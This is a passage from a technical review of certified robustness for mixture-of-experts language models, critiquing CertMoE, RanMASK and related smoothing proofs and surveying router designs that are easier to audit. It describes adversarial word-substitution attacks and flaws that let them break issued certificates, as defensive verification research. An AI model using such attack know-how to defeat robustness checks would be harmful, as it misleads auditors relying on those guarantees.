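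The theorem has a second fault, which would matter even for a smooth router. Its proof limits how far the score of the right class can fall but ignores that a rival's score can rise. Suppose the scores are 0.6 and 0.4 and each can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The formula gives a radius of 0.2, yet at a distance of 0.15 the scores can be 0.45 and 0.55. The true limit is 0.1. The companion theorem for the combined model counts both changes:

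$$\epsilon = \min_k \frac{\alpha\, m_k - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha \sum_i \big(2R_i + s_i\,(L_i^{(y)} + L_i^{(k)})\big)},$$

where $L_i^{(y)}$ and $L_i^{(k)}$ refer to the scores of the right class and of class $k$. This result is sound for a smooth mixture, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a correct radius for the robust model alone. It still does not cover the hard router in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues compute no certified radius for any image, so the percentages in the table all come from searches.

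A valid version for hard top-1 selection could use the smaller of two radii, one for the route and one for the selected expert's answer, as Horváth and colleagues do. To extend beyond the nearest route change, the proof would have to show that every expert the router can reach predicts the same class throughout the perturbation set, though the experts' scores could differ. This works because each expert here is a whole classifier. An expert inside a language model outputs an intermediate vector, which has no answer to compare.

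### Why experts should differ, and where they should agree

Auditing experts one at a time is informative only if the experts differ, but then a change of route can replace an approved behaviour with an unapproved one. If experts 1 and 2 compute the same function, switching between them is harmless, but auditing them separately reveals nothing more than auditing one, because they share any fault.

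Ordinary training does not guarantee the distinct experts an auditor wants. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* proves that a sparse mixture can learn the overall distribution of its data without any separation between experts, so good predictions are not evidence that the experts are distinct. To recover the individual experts, the paper has to assume that they differ in function. Puigcerver and colleagues also object to experts that all learn similar functions, but on the grounds that they waste the model's capacity.

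The best reply is that experts need to agree only where they can replace each other. Suppose that in the running example expert 1 outputs $x$ and expert 2 outputs $y$. The two swap only on the diagonal $y = x$, where their outputs are equal, so every flip between them has a jump of zero. They can still disagree away from the diagonal. At (2, −1), for example, they output 2 and −1. Of the six pairs of experts in this example, only 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, ever swap across a boundary, so the other four pairs need not agree anywhere.

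The reply has a limit, because an expert cannot change its behaviour abruptly if it is to be robust itself. If two experts agree on the boundary and have Lipschitz constants $L_i$ and $L_j$, then at a distance $d$ from it they can differ by at most

$$(L_i + L_j)\,d.$$

With both constants equal to 1, experts can differ by 2.2, as in the example with constant outputs, only at hidden states at least 1.1 from the boundary. The hidden state (1.0, 0.8) is 0.141 away, so the experts can differ there by at most 0.28. How distinct experts can be in practice therefore depends on how far the tokens in real text lie from the boundaries. Experts can specialise and still agree near the boundaries if most tokens lie far from every tie, but if most tokens lie close to one, agreeing near the boundaries means agreeing on most of the text.

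The distances to the nearest flip in a sample of text show which case holds. Where the distance exceeds the size of the perturbation set, the audit of the selected experts applies. For the other tokens, the auditor can treat both neighbouring experts as acceptable once both have passed the audit, or can require the jump to be small:

$$s\,\|E_j(h') - E_i(h')\| \le \tau \quad \text{at every } h' \text{ in } B \text{ where } i \text{ and } j \text{ tie for the last place.}$$

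This condition allows flips, but each can change the layer's output by at most $\tau$. In the square used earlier, experts 1 and 2 tie along the diagonal from (0.7, 0.7) to (1.1, 1.1). The jump there is always close to 1 if the experts' outputs are constant, and always zero if their outputs are $x$ and $y$. In a language model, a proof would have to bound the difference between two experts over a flat slice of a space with thousands of dimensions. Running both experts at sampled ties takes much less computation, but it can only disprove the condition, not prove it.

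## Certifying routes by random sampling

Random sampling can support a certificate if the system's answer is itself a vote over randomly altered copies of the input. Horváth and colleagues used this technique, known as randomised smoothing, for their certified image selector. *CertMoE* applies it to routes in language models.

### A vote over masked copies

Suppose a classifier has to label a ten-word film review as positive or negative. One can run it on every pair of words, masking the other eight each time, and choose the label that most of the 45 masked copies receive.

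Each word is visible in only 9 of the 45 copies, so if an attacker replaces one word, the other 36 copies are unchanged and the classifier gives the same answers on them. If it labelled 38 copies of the original review "positive", it still labels at least 29 that way, whatever the new word is, and the majority label stays the same. Two changed words are visible in 17 copies, which leaves only 21 guaranteed "positive" labels, less than half. The certificate therefore covers one changed word but not two.

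Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, prove the general bound for images. For a text of $n$ words with $s$ left visible and $d$ changed, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

No label's share of the vote can move by more than $\Delta$. A leading label with share $p$ keeps its majority as long as $p - \Delta > 0.5$.

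A 40-word review with eight visible words has about 77 million copies, so the vote has to be estimated from a random sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula, gives a lower limit for $p$. If 420 of 500 sampled copies vote "positive", the true share is at least 81 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The certificate uses that figure for $p$ and has a failure probability of 5 per cent. Levine and Feizi point out that the guarantee applies to the true majority over all copies, so a deployed system that votes on a sample has a further chance of error.

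The bound is useful only with heavy masking. For a single changed word, $\Delta$ equals $s/n$, the share of words left visible. If more than half the words are visible, the changed word appears in more than half of the copies, and the classifier could change its answer on all of those copies. Levine and Feizi kept only 45 of the 784 pixels in pictures of handwritten digits and could then certify more than half of the pictures against any change to eight pixels.

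Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted the method to text under the name RanMASK. Heavy masking suits some texts better than others. A news story contains many words that reveal its topic, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on one word, such as "love". The bound requires that word to be hidden in most copies, which then no longer show the sentiment. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, Zeng and colleagues could not train a working classifier with 90 per cent of the words masked.

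Large language models also handle masked text poorly. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) therefore have the model fill in the masked words before it classifies the copy. If the masking rate is high, they delete the masks instead. CertMoE builds on their method, SelfDenoise, and on RanMASK.

### From votes to a pool of experts

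CertMoE first condenses a sentence's routes, one for each token at each layer, into a single route per layer. It counts how many tokens the router sends to each expert and keeps the $k$ experts with the highest counts. It repeats both steps on many masked copies of the sentence. The smoothed selection probability $q_i$ is the share of copies in which expert $i$ is among the top $k$.

The $k$ experts with the highest probabilities form the smoothed route $T$. The $Z$ experts with the highest probabilities form a larger pool $A$. The method certifies that the smoothed route stays inside $A$ for every text with at most $d$ changed words if

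$$\min_{i \in T} q_i - \max_{j \notin A} q_j > 2\beta\Delta.$$

The constant $\beta$ is at most 1, so setting it to 1 is safe. Each probability can then move by at most $\Delta$. If the condition holds, every expert in $T$ still has a higher probability than every expert outside the pool, so none from outside the pool can reach the top $k$.

Suppose the four-expert router with top-2 selection from the running example is applied to copies of a ten-word sentence, each with two words visible. The smoothed probabilities of experts 1 to 4 are 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.05, which add up to 2 because every copy selects two experts. The smoothed route is {1, 3}. With the pool {1, 3}, which amounts to exact stability, the gap is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, which exceeds the 0.40 needed for one changed word but not the 0.76 needed for two. With the pool {1, 2, 3}, the gap is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, so the certificate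 covers two changed words.

CertMoE next builds a restricted model in which each layer's router selects the top $k$ experts only from that layer's pool. It then certifies this model's label with a vote over masked copies, much as in the review example. The final certified radius is the smallest number of changed words allowed by any layer or by the label certificate.

Each certificate has its own failure probability. By a union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. CertMoE allows 5 per cent for all the routing certificates together and 5 per cent for the label. In the small Qwen model, which has 24 layers, the routing share comes to about 0.2 per cent per layer. The condition compares the weakest expert on the route with the strongest outside the pool, so the limits for all 60 experts in a layer have to hold at once. Splitting the 5 per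 cent evenly over 1,440 limits loosens them only slightly. An expert selected in all 500 sampled copies would still have a lower limit of 98 per cent.

### What the attacks broke

*CertMoE* motivates the routing stage with a measurement on SST-2, where changes to the input altered the routes of more than half of the tokens in both Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A requirement that every token keep its exact route would therefore fail for almost any text. The measurement does not show how many of these route changes affected the label.

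The main experiments used these two models and Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct, which selects 2 of 16 experts in each of 32 layers. The tasks were SST-2, which has two labels, and AG News, in which the model sorts news stories into four topics. The researchers drew 100 test texts from each. They masked 20 per cent of the words, used 100 copies for each prediction and 500 for each certificate, and attacked every certified text. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger mostly alter characters within words. Each attack could change up to the number of words the certificate covered.

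The violation rate is the share of issued certificates for which at least one attack finds a text inside the certified radius that changes the label. Each arrow in the table points from the original method's figure to the figure for the same method with the routing stage added.

| Model and method | SST-2: texts certified | SST-2: violation rate | AG News: texts certified | AG News: violation rate |
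|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RanMASK | 94 → 64 | 33.0% → 6.3% | 89 → 78 | 10.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen, SelfDenoise | 96 → 42 | 38.5% → 11.9% | 84 → 81 | 17.9% → 17.3% |
| DeepSeek, RanMASK | 89 → 44 | 39.3% → 9.1% | 72 → 31 | 30.1% → 6.5% |
| DeepSeek, SelfDenoise | 86 → 22 | 39.1% → 0% | 65 → 36 | 13.9% → 11.1% |
| Phi, RanMASK | 94 → 38 | 36.2% → 0% | 89 → 27 | 7.9% → 0% |
| Phi, SelfDenoise | 90 → 31 | 35.6% → 0% | 89 → 26 | 20.2% → 0% |

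The violation rate and the number of certified texts both fell in all twelve comparisons, though one fall in the violation rate was tiny. The original methods were clearly unsound on SST-2. With a failure probability of 10 per cent, a sound method would issue at most ten false certificates per hundred texts on average, but RanMASK issued at least 31 on the Qwen model.

The low violation rates are weaker evidence that certificates are sound than the high rates are that they are unsound. Zero violations among 22 certificates is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent, even under the same attacks. *CertMoE* tests whether each rate exceeds 10 per cent and mostly finds no significant excess once the routing stage is in place, but this does not show that the certificates are sound. Stronger attacks might also find more violations.

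Sampling error can also raise the measured violation rate. If 55 per cent of all copies of a changed text receive the original label, fewer than 50 copies in a sample of 100 will receive it about 13 per cent of the time. An attack that tried ten such texts would produce at least one apparent violation about three times in four. Anyone measuring violations should therefore recheck each one with a much larger sample.

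### Whether a changed route invalidates a certificate

*CertMoE* attributes the broken certificates to routing. It argues that existing methods assume the model performs the same computation on every input. If a changed word sends tokens to different experts, the certificate no longer describes the function the model computes.

The theorems behind smoothing make no such assumption. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a version for images with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading label has a share of at least $p_A$ and the runner-up has at most $p_B$, the smoothed label is constant within a distance of

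$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. They state the result for "any deterministic or random function". The argument about the film review never looked inside the classifier either. A copy that hides the changed word is the same text as before, so it takes the same routes and gets the same label. On the remaining copies, the proof already allows any label at all, including one produced by different experts.

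With fixed weights and computing conditions, a mixture-of-experts model, including its router, is a single function from text to label. If the router's choice of experts often changes between masked copies of a text, the votes on those copies may be less unanimous. A sound method would then produce fewer certificates or smaller radii, without producing more false certificates.

The masking rate is a better explanation for the violations. At 20 per cent masking, a changed word is visible in about 80 per cent of the copies. Even if every copy of the original text agrees, the unchanged copies guarantee only about 20 per cent of the vote. One of the broken RanMASK certificates was for the text "is this progress?", which TextFooler changed to "is this breakthrough?". With two of the three words visible, "progress" appears in two of the three possible copies, so no count of votes could have proved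 that the label survives its replacement. (If the question mark counts as a word, it appears in three of the four copies.)

The certificates that survived the attacks may be true, but the same objection applies and the votes do not prove them. CertMoE certified "it is like a poem." and the attacks found no violation, but each masked copy shows four of the five words, so "poem" appears in four of the five possible copies. At this masking rate, the routing condition with $\beta = 1$ would also need a gap of about 1.6 between two probabilities, which is impossible because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

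A comparison with a dense model, which has no router, would help to settle the question. If the same certificates broke about as often on that model under the same attacks, routing could not be the main cause. *CertMoE* does not include one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on a dense model in *CERT-ED*, but they masked 80 to 95 per cent of the words, so their results do not provide this comparison.

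### How unsupported certificates could pass

Part of the answer is the constant $\beta$, which Zeng and colleagues introduced to tighten the bound. When an attacker changes some words, the leading label can lose only the votes it had on copies that show any of those positions. In their theorem, $\beta$ is the share of those copies that voted for the label on the original text, and the label loses at most $\beta\Delta$. This is correct if $\beta$ is computed for the positions the attacker chooses. Nobody knows those positions in advance, so a certificate has to assume the worst choice.

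Zeng and colleagues instead estimated $\beta$ by averaging over random positions. They found that the average comes very close to $p$, the label's share of the whole vote, and used $p$ in its place. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. Take a 20-word review with only one word visible in each copy, and suppose 13 of the 20 copies vote "positive". For four changed words, $\Delta$ is 0.2, and the approximation gives

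$$0.65 - 0.65 \times 0.2 = 0.52,$$

which is above one half and earns a certificate. An attacker who turns four of the 13 positive words into negative ones leaves nine positive votes out of 20, and the label changes. For those four positions the true $\beta$ is 1, and the correct bound, 0.45, would have refused the certificate. *MaskPure* (2024), a later smoothing method, makes the same approximation.

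CertMoE's version of $\beta$ is harder to estimate because an expert outside the pool can gain selections as well as lose them, and the gain depends on how the router treats words the attacker might introduce. A new word might bring expert 4 into the route of every copy that shows it, and no number of samples from the original text would reveal this. The paper nevertheless follows earlier practice and uses its sampled probabilities to estimate $\beta$ for the routes and a similar constant for the label. The resulting limits do not have the stated failure probability, because the error comes from estimating the wrong quantity and more samples would not remove it.

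Even this approximation should not produce certificates at 20 per cent masking. With $\beta$ set to $p$, the share remaining after one changed word is about $0.2p$, far below one half. Yet Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of one word on SST-2 at that masking rate. This may be because their pseudocode raises $d$ from 0 until the condition fails, then returns the first value that failed instead of the last one that passed. At $d = 0$ the condition requires only a clear majority, so every correctly labelled text that has one receives a radius of at least one. *MaskPure* reports a median radius of one on AG News with only 10 per cent of the words masked, and that result has the same problem.

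If *CertMoE* ran RanMASK with this rule, its 94 certificates on SST-2 show little more than that the model labelled 94 texts correctly. A violation rate of a third would then measure how often changing one word can change a correct label, and a rate that high is unsurprising for short reviews. The pseudocode for CertMoE itself selects the largest $d$ that satisfies the conditions, so it does not contain this error. Without the error, non-zero radii at 20 per cent masking would have to come from constants that are too low.

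### From the sentence to each token

The routing certificates concern the experts that tokens select most often over a sentence, so single tokens can still select experts outside the pool. The certificates therefore don't establish the last step of the argument, that the restricted model and the original model give identical outputs. That step would follow if every token selected only experts from the pool.

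Suppose the running router processes a sentence of ten tokens. Eight have the route {1, 3} and two have {2, 4}, so the counts for experts 1 to 4 are 8, 2, 8 and 2. The sentence-level route is {1, 3}, which is inside the pool {1, 2, 3}. But two tokens use expert 4, which the restricted model has to replace with another expert. Its hidden states for those tokens therefore differ from the unrestricted model's even before an attacker changes anything, and attention carries the difference to other tokens.

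On SST-2, the pool for the small Qwen model held 12 of 60 experts. If 20 tokens each selected four experts uniformly at random, they would use about 45 different experts in a layer. Real tokens share experts more than that, but a pool of 12 will still leave out some experts that a typical sentence uses. The conclusion about the original model can therefore be false even if the containment theorem is true.

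The conclusion also equates one run of the original model on the full text with a majority vote of the restricted model on masked copies. These can disagree even if the pool contains every expert, because hiding words can change the label. In *CertMoE*, users request certification when they need it, and the model otherwise runs normally. A smoothing certificate would not cover those normal runs. For the certificate to apply, the operator would have to give users the result of the vote, which would take many runs per answer.

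The pool is also a problem because it comes from the original text. To use the restricted model on a changed text, the operator would need the original text's pool, but may never have seen the original text. Computing a new pool from the changed text would give a different restricted model, which the label certificate would not cover. The full model doesn't have this problem because it uses the same router and experts for every text.

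### Why fewer certificates broke

Although the proof has gaps, violations did drop, and selective abstention could account for much of the drop. On SST-2, the attacks broke 31 of RanMASK's 94 certificates for the Qwen model, leaving 63 intact. With the routing stage, they broke 4 of 64, leaving 60. If the routing stage had withheld certificates from 30 of the 94 texts at random, about 21 of the remaining 64 would have broken. Almost none would have broken if it had picked the 30 most fragile texts, even with no change to the model under attack.

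*CertMoE* argues that a cautious method should abstain on such texts. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the routing information is what identifies them. A simpler rule could withhold certificates from texts where the leading label has the smallest lead. If that rule reached the same violation rate at 64 certificates, the routing stage would add computation without any benefit. The paper does not report this comparison.

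Abstention is probably only part of the explanation. In two of the five case studies ("it is like a poem." and a sentence about a film's "soft, percolating magic"), an attack broke the RanMASK certificate but found no violation when the routing stage had certified the same text. Each attack targets the smoothed model of the method being tested, which for the routing stage is the restricted model. That model may respond less to single words. It may also have received a smaller certified radius, which would let the attacker change fewer words. Smaller radii are unlikely to explain everything, though, because the researchers found lower violation rates at each fraction of changed words in the settings they plotted.

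The results for different pool sizes are the most revealing. They come from RanMASK on SST-2 with the Qwen model.

| Experts in the pool | Texts certified | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | none issued |
| 12 | 64 | 6.3% |
| 24 | 69 | 44.9% |
| 36 | 84 | 48.2% |
| 48 | 93 | 40.9% |
| All 60, no routing stage | 94 | 33.0% |

The paper describes the first row as exact stability, although the model selects four experts, not six. Either way, the strictest setting certified no text.

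Increasing the pool from 12 to 24 experts added only five certificates but raised the number of broken ones from 4 to 31. If the larger pool certified the same texts plus five others, at least 22 texts withstood the attacks with 12 experts and failed with 24. Abstention cannot explain that difference, because the method certified those texts with both pools.

*CertMoE* explains that a large pool constrains the routes less and leaves the restricted model with more possible selections to account for. But the label certificate is meant to account for them, and it should not be issued whenever the label might change. In a sound method, a poor pool size would produce fewer certificates or smaller radii, but the violation rate would stay within its stated limit. Here three of the four pool sizes that produced certificates gave higher violation rates than the original method.

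The researchers chose the pool size for each model and dataset on separate validation texts, which is proper practice for such a setting. But because pool size affects violations, users would have to attack the certified texts to find out whether they had chosen well. For the Qwen model on AG News, the researchers chose a pool of 36 experts, a size at which nearly half of the certificates on SST-2 broke.

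The method also records which stage refused a certificate. On SST-2, refusals by the routing stage became more common from Qwen to DeepSeek to Phi, and *CertMoE* attributes this to the finer division into experts in larger models. That does not fit Phi, which is the largest of the three but has only 16 experts. The number of layers is a more likely cause, since every layer has to pass and Qwen has 24 layers, DeepSeek 27 and Phi 32. The pools in this comparison also shrank relative to the number of selected experts $k$, from about 3 times $k$ in Qwen to 2.2 times in DeepSeek and 2 times in Phi.

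### A smoothing certificate for routes

The original theorem can certify routes without the restricted model. Fix a pool $A$ for each layer from one set of samples, and let $u(x)$ be the share of masked copies of a text $x$ on which the full model gives the label $y$ and every token at every layer selects only experts from its pool. For a single copy, this is a question with a yes-or-no answer, so the theorem applies to it directly:

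$$u(x') \ge u(x) - \Delta.$$

If the lower bound on $u(x)$ is 0.95 and $\Delta$ is 0.2, then at least 75 per cent of the copies of any permitted changed text get the label $y$ and use only experts from the pool. This guarantee needs neither an estimate of $\beta$ nor a union bound over layers. But an outside expert may run in up to a quarter of the copies, which might be too many for an auditor who wants to exclude a faulty expert.

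It is unclear whether real models would pass. If even one token leaves the pool at one layer, the answer for that copy is "no", so the pools would probably have to be large. Heavy masking is also a problem, because the mask symbols have routes too. With 90 per cent of the words masked, the result would mostly describe how the router treats the mask symbol.

Deleting words instead of masking them avoids this, and Huang and colleagues provide a certificate for it. Theirs also covers inserted and deleted words, whereas adding one word to a text voids any certificate that covers only replacements. If each word is deleted with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, the leading label has a share of at least $\mu$ and the runner-up has at most $\mu'$, the number of edits it covers is

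$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \frac{2 + \mu' - \mu}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula gives five edits with 90 per cent deletion and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, but zero with 20 per cent deletion, even if the vote is unanimous. It makes no assumption about the classifier, so the outcome "label $y$ with every route inside the pool" can replace the label.

Every version of sampling requires a lot of computation. At CertMoE's sample sizes, the original method runs the model 600 times per text, and the routing stage roughly doubles that. *CluCERT*, which presents a newer smoothing method for language models, also lists the computation needed for repeated sampling among the main limitations of earlier work.

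All these results are for tasks that assign one label to a text. *CertMoE* suggests extending the method to generated text by treating each new token as a classification. The failure probabilities would then add up over the answer, so keeping the total to 10 per cent for a 200-token reply would allow only 0.05 per cent per token. The operator would also have to choose every token by a vote over altered copies of the prompt and of the answer so far.

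## Designing a router that is easier to check

A developer can make a router easier to check by limiting, before training, how it can route inputs. The designs below range from routes that a person specifies in full to routes that training only nudges towards a chosen answer.

### A fixed table from token to expert

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the router with a lookup table, fixed before training, that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. The expert still transforms the token's hidden state, but the choice of expert depends only on which token it is.

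Checking a route then takes one lookup. If the perturbation set swaps "film" for "movie", the auditor compares two entries in the table. A misspelt word may split into several tokens, each of which needs its own lookup. Tokens that were not replaced keep their experts even if their hidden states change, so replacing three tokens can change at most three routes per layer. Rounding does not affect the routes, and there are no ties. A limit on expert capacity can still drop tokens, because a table cannot balance the load perfectly when some tokens are far more common than others.

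The auditor can print the exact list of tokens that each expert receives, but in a random table the list is arbitrary and gives no information about meaning. With 64 experts, a text of 100 different tokens would use about 51 of them, whatever its subject. The word "bank" goes to the same expert whether the text is about rivers or loans.

The list does not make the expert easy to audit either. Attention has already mixed the surrounding text into the hidden state, so the expert can receive a huge range of vectors for "bank". An auditor who knows which tokens reach the expert still has to bound their hidden states.

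Roller and colleagues compared several tables on Reddit conversations, in a model where one layer had 64 experts.

| How the layer chooses an expert | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No experts, same computation per token | 24.96 |
| Learned router, top-1 | 23.73 |
| Random table | 23.27 |
| Table that balances the load | 23.23 |
| Table that groups similar tokens | 23.99 |
| Table that spreads similar tokens over all experts | 23.22 |
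| Table based on position in the text | 25.14 |

The fixed tables did not hurt performance here, and the random one performed better than the learned router. With five such layers of 16 experts each, the learned router did better by 0.34. Roller and colleagues suspect that learning matters more when there are few experts. These were small models, and learned routers have changed since 2021, so the comparison may not hold today.

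The table that groups similar tokens would be the easiest for a person to label, but it performed worst among the tables based on the token itself. Roller and colleagues suggest this is because similar tokens need fine distinctions, which several experts can make better than one. If they are right, grouping tokens to make the table easy to describe also makes the model perform worse.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a family of models that uses fixed tables. The first several layers choose experts by a predefined function of the token, and the later layers use learned routers. The tables replaced ordinary dense layers, so their use doesn't show that a table matches a learned router at that depth. But having the tables in the first layers helps with verification, which has to proceed upwards from the first layer. In the earlier example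 of a 100-token prompt and 24 layers, each table layer would remove 100 of the 2,400 stability proofs, and no flip in those layers could widen the bounds for the learned routers above.

### Experts tied to labelled data

Another option is to fix where each expert's training data comes from and leave the selection to a learned router. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model this way for organisations that cannot share their data. Each data owner freezes a copy of the same public model and adds a new expert beside its feed-forward network. The owner then trains the new expert and its row of the router, using only the owner's data. The row starts as the average of vectors that summarise a sample of the owner's documents. The developer then combines all the experts in one model and stacks their rows into one router matrix.

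Exclusion is easy to check if the developer deletes the expert's row, because the router then cannot select that expert on any input. The proof needs no perturbation set or bounds. In the running example, deleting expert 1's row changes the route at (1.0, 0.8) from {1, 3} to {2, 3}. Hidden states that were not routed to expert 1 keep their routes.

Deletion also removes the influence of the owner's data, since no other expert or row learned from it. An optional last step weakens this guarantee. Shi and colleagues can use a classifier trained on the closed data to find public documents that resemble it, then tune all the rows together on those documents. The other rows may then retain some influence from the deleted source. An auditor who wants the strict guarantee should ask whether the developer skipped this step or repeated it without that owner's data.

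An expert's label describes its training data but doesn't constrain the router, which still selects experts by a linear top-k comparison and can send a line of code to the expert trained on news. Training also compares each new closed expert only with the public one, so closed experts first compete with each other after the merger. Shi and colleagues add a negative bias to each new expert's score to compensate. An auditor might first test the untrained comparisons between closed experts.

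On 31 tasks, the merged model reportedly improved on the public model by 41 per cent on average and beat an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. However, it is much less sparse than most current models. The largest version has 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters active.

### Reducing the router's input to two numbers

The remaining designs learn the whole route but restrict how the router computes its scores. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, first compress the hidden state with a matrix $W$ into a short vector $q = W h$, usually of only two numbers. Each expert has an anchor $k_i$, a learned vector in the same small space, and its score is

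$$z_i = \phi(\|q\|)\;\psi(\|k_i\|)\;\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $q$ and the anchor. In the language-model experiments, $\phi(\|q\|) = 1 + \tanh(\|q\|)$, which stays between 1 and 2 however long $q$ becomes. The other factor, $\psi(\|k_i\|) = 1 + (\|k_i\| - 1)/4$, reduces the advantage of a long anchor.

The small space is the design's main advantage for an auditor, although Yang and colleagues do not present it that way. Because $\phi$ multiplies every expert's score by the same positive number, it does not affect top-k selection. The route therefore depends only on the direction of $q$, which in two dimensions is a single angle. Any two experts tie at exactly two angles, so ties among 64 experts occur at no more than 4,032 angles. The auditor can sort these angles to map the whole router as a circle divided into arcs, each with one route. At most 4,032 of the roughly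 4.4 billion possible top-8 routes can occur in this design.

Their best model gives each expert 16 anchors and combines the scores:

$$z_i = \log \sum_{m=1}^{16} \exp(z_{i,m}).$$

Now $\phi$ acts inside the exponentials and can affect the ranking, so the auditor needs a map of the plane instead of the circle. This is still manageable, because a million small squares cover a bounded part of the plane finely. For a linear router with 64 experts, 63 directions matter, and splitting the range in half along each would give about $9 \times 10^{18}$ pieces. In either version, the map covers one router, and the auditor still has to propagate bounds through the earlier layers to get the bounds on $q$.

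### What the Lipschitz control covers

The name L2R refers to "Lipschitz-controlled" routing. Yang and colleagues prove that the slope of a score is limited as long as $q$ is never shorter than some $\varepsilon_q$:

$$\|\nabla_q z_i\| \le \psi_{\max}\left(L_\phi + \frac{\phi_{\max}}{\varepsilon_q}\right).$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ and $\psi_{\max}$ are the largest values of the two factors, and $L_\phi$ limits the slope of $\phi$. The bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon_q$ approaches zero, because a tiny movement can reverse the direction of a very short vector. A linear router avoids this problem because, with its weights fixed, the slope of each logit is the length of the expert's row at every hidden state. L2R controls the effect of making $q$ longer, and Yang and colleagues say they do not claim global smoothness.

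The running example shows the difference if we treat its four rows as anchors and its hidden states as values of $q$. The route is {1, 3} at all three points below, and the nearest flip is at the tie between experts 1 and 2 on the diagonal.

| $q$ | Linear gap, expert 1 over 2 | L2R gap, expert 1 over 2 | Distance to the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.08) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.014 |
| (1.0, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.141 |
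| (10, 8) | 4.00 | 0.39 | 1.414 |

The linear gap grows in proportion to the distance. The L2R gap hardly changes while the distance grows a hundredfold, so a token whose gap looks safe can be very close to a flip. The bound also applies to $q$, and converting a distance into a change in the hidden state means dividing it by the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The bound covers only the scores, and the layer's output still jumps at a tie because of top-k selection.

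### How stable L2R was under noise

Yang and colleagues trained versions of OLMoE with different routers. The margin in their table is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, and the low-margin rate is the share of tokens with a margin below 0.2. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each number in the router's input. The last two columns give the share of tokens that kept the same top expert and the Jaccard overlap between the eight experts selected with and without the noise.

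| Router | Mean margin | Low-margin rate | Same top expert | Overlap of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | not given | not given | 97.4% | 0.968 |
| Linear with the bounded score | not given | not given | 98.5% | 0.981 |
| X-MoE, an earlier cosine router | 0.071 | 94.2% | 95.7% | 0.968 |
| Two numbers, ordinary product | 0.011 | 99.9% | 67.3% | 0.831 |
| L2R, one anchor per expert | 0.181 | 70.4% | 98.5% | 0.992 |
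| L2R, 16 anchors per expert | 0.172 | 67.0% | not given | not given |

The margins are weak evidence. There is no linear router to compare them with, they come from scores on different scales, and with top-8 selection a flip happens between the eighth and ninth experts.

The noise test is more useful. Swapping one of eight experts lowers the overlap by 0.22, so an average of 0.992 means at most about 4 per cent of routes changed, compared with at most about 14 per cent for the linear router. For the top expert, though, the bounded score did just as well without the compression. Compression with an ordinary product made routing far less stable. In the single-anchor version, the limit on the length of $q$ does not affect top-k selection, so the improvement must come from the anchors and from what the model learned in training. The noise test did not include the 16-anchor version, which had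 the best benchmark results.

As with linear routers, testing with random noise underestimates what an attacker could do. This noise typically moves the hidden state by only about 0.03 along the two directions that $W$ uses, so an attacker could disturb the route as much with a change of that length aimed along them.

L2R shows no loss of quality so far. After 10 billion training tokens, the 16-anchor version averaged 43.3 per cent over eight benchmark scores, against 39.6 for the linear router. Four of the eight scores come from MMLU, a test with four options per question, on which both models scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 76.6 per cent. Generating each token took about 8 per cent longer with L2R. The training run was too short to show whether two numbers are enough for a large finished model.

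### Reading an expert from its weights

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, restrict both the router and the experts. Their router compresses the hidden state to a vector of 64 numbers and scales it to length one. Each expert has a centroid, also of length one, and its score is the cosine of the angle between the centroid and the token's vector. Because all the vectors have the same length, the router selects the experts whose centroids are nearest to the token's vector.

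Each expert is as small as an expert can be. It reads the hidden state along one direction $u_i$ and writes along one direction $v_i$:

$$E_i(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(u_i \cdot h)\, v_i.$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that never falls below about −0.28. The expert's output is therefore always a multiple of one known vector, and almost never a large negative multiple. This makes it much easier to audit experts one at a time. A short calculation could check a property such as "this expert never strongly promotes words from a given list in the final scores" if the output went straight to the model's last step, but in practice later layers process it first.

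To label the experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak passed each $v_i$ through the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores and looked at the ten highest-scoring words. One expert's words included "before, after, prior, earlier", and another's were European capitals. They call such experts monosemantic (having one meaning) "by construction". But by their own count, only about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts were clear specialists and 65 per cent were moderately mixed, so a single output direction does not guarantee a single meaning.

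The labels also come from the experts' output vectors rather than the router's centroids, so they describe what an expert contributes when the router selects it, which may be rarely. Blocking one expert with a temporal label lowered the probability of temporal words by 34 per cent on suitable prompts, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts labelled for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

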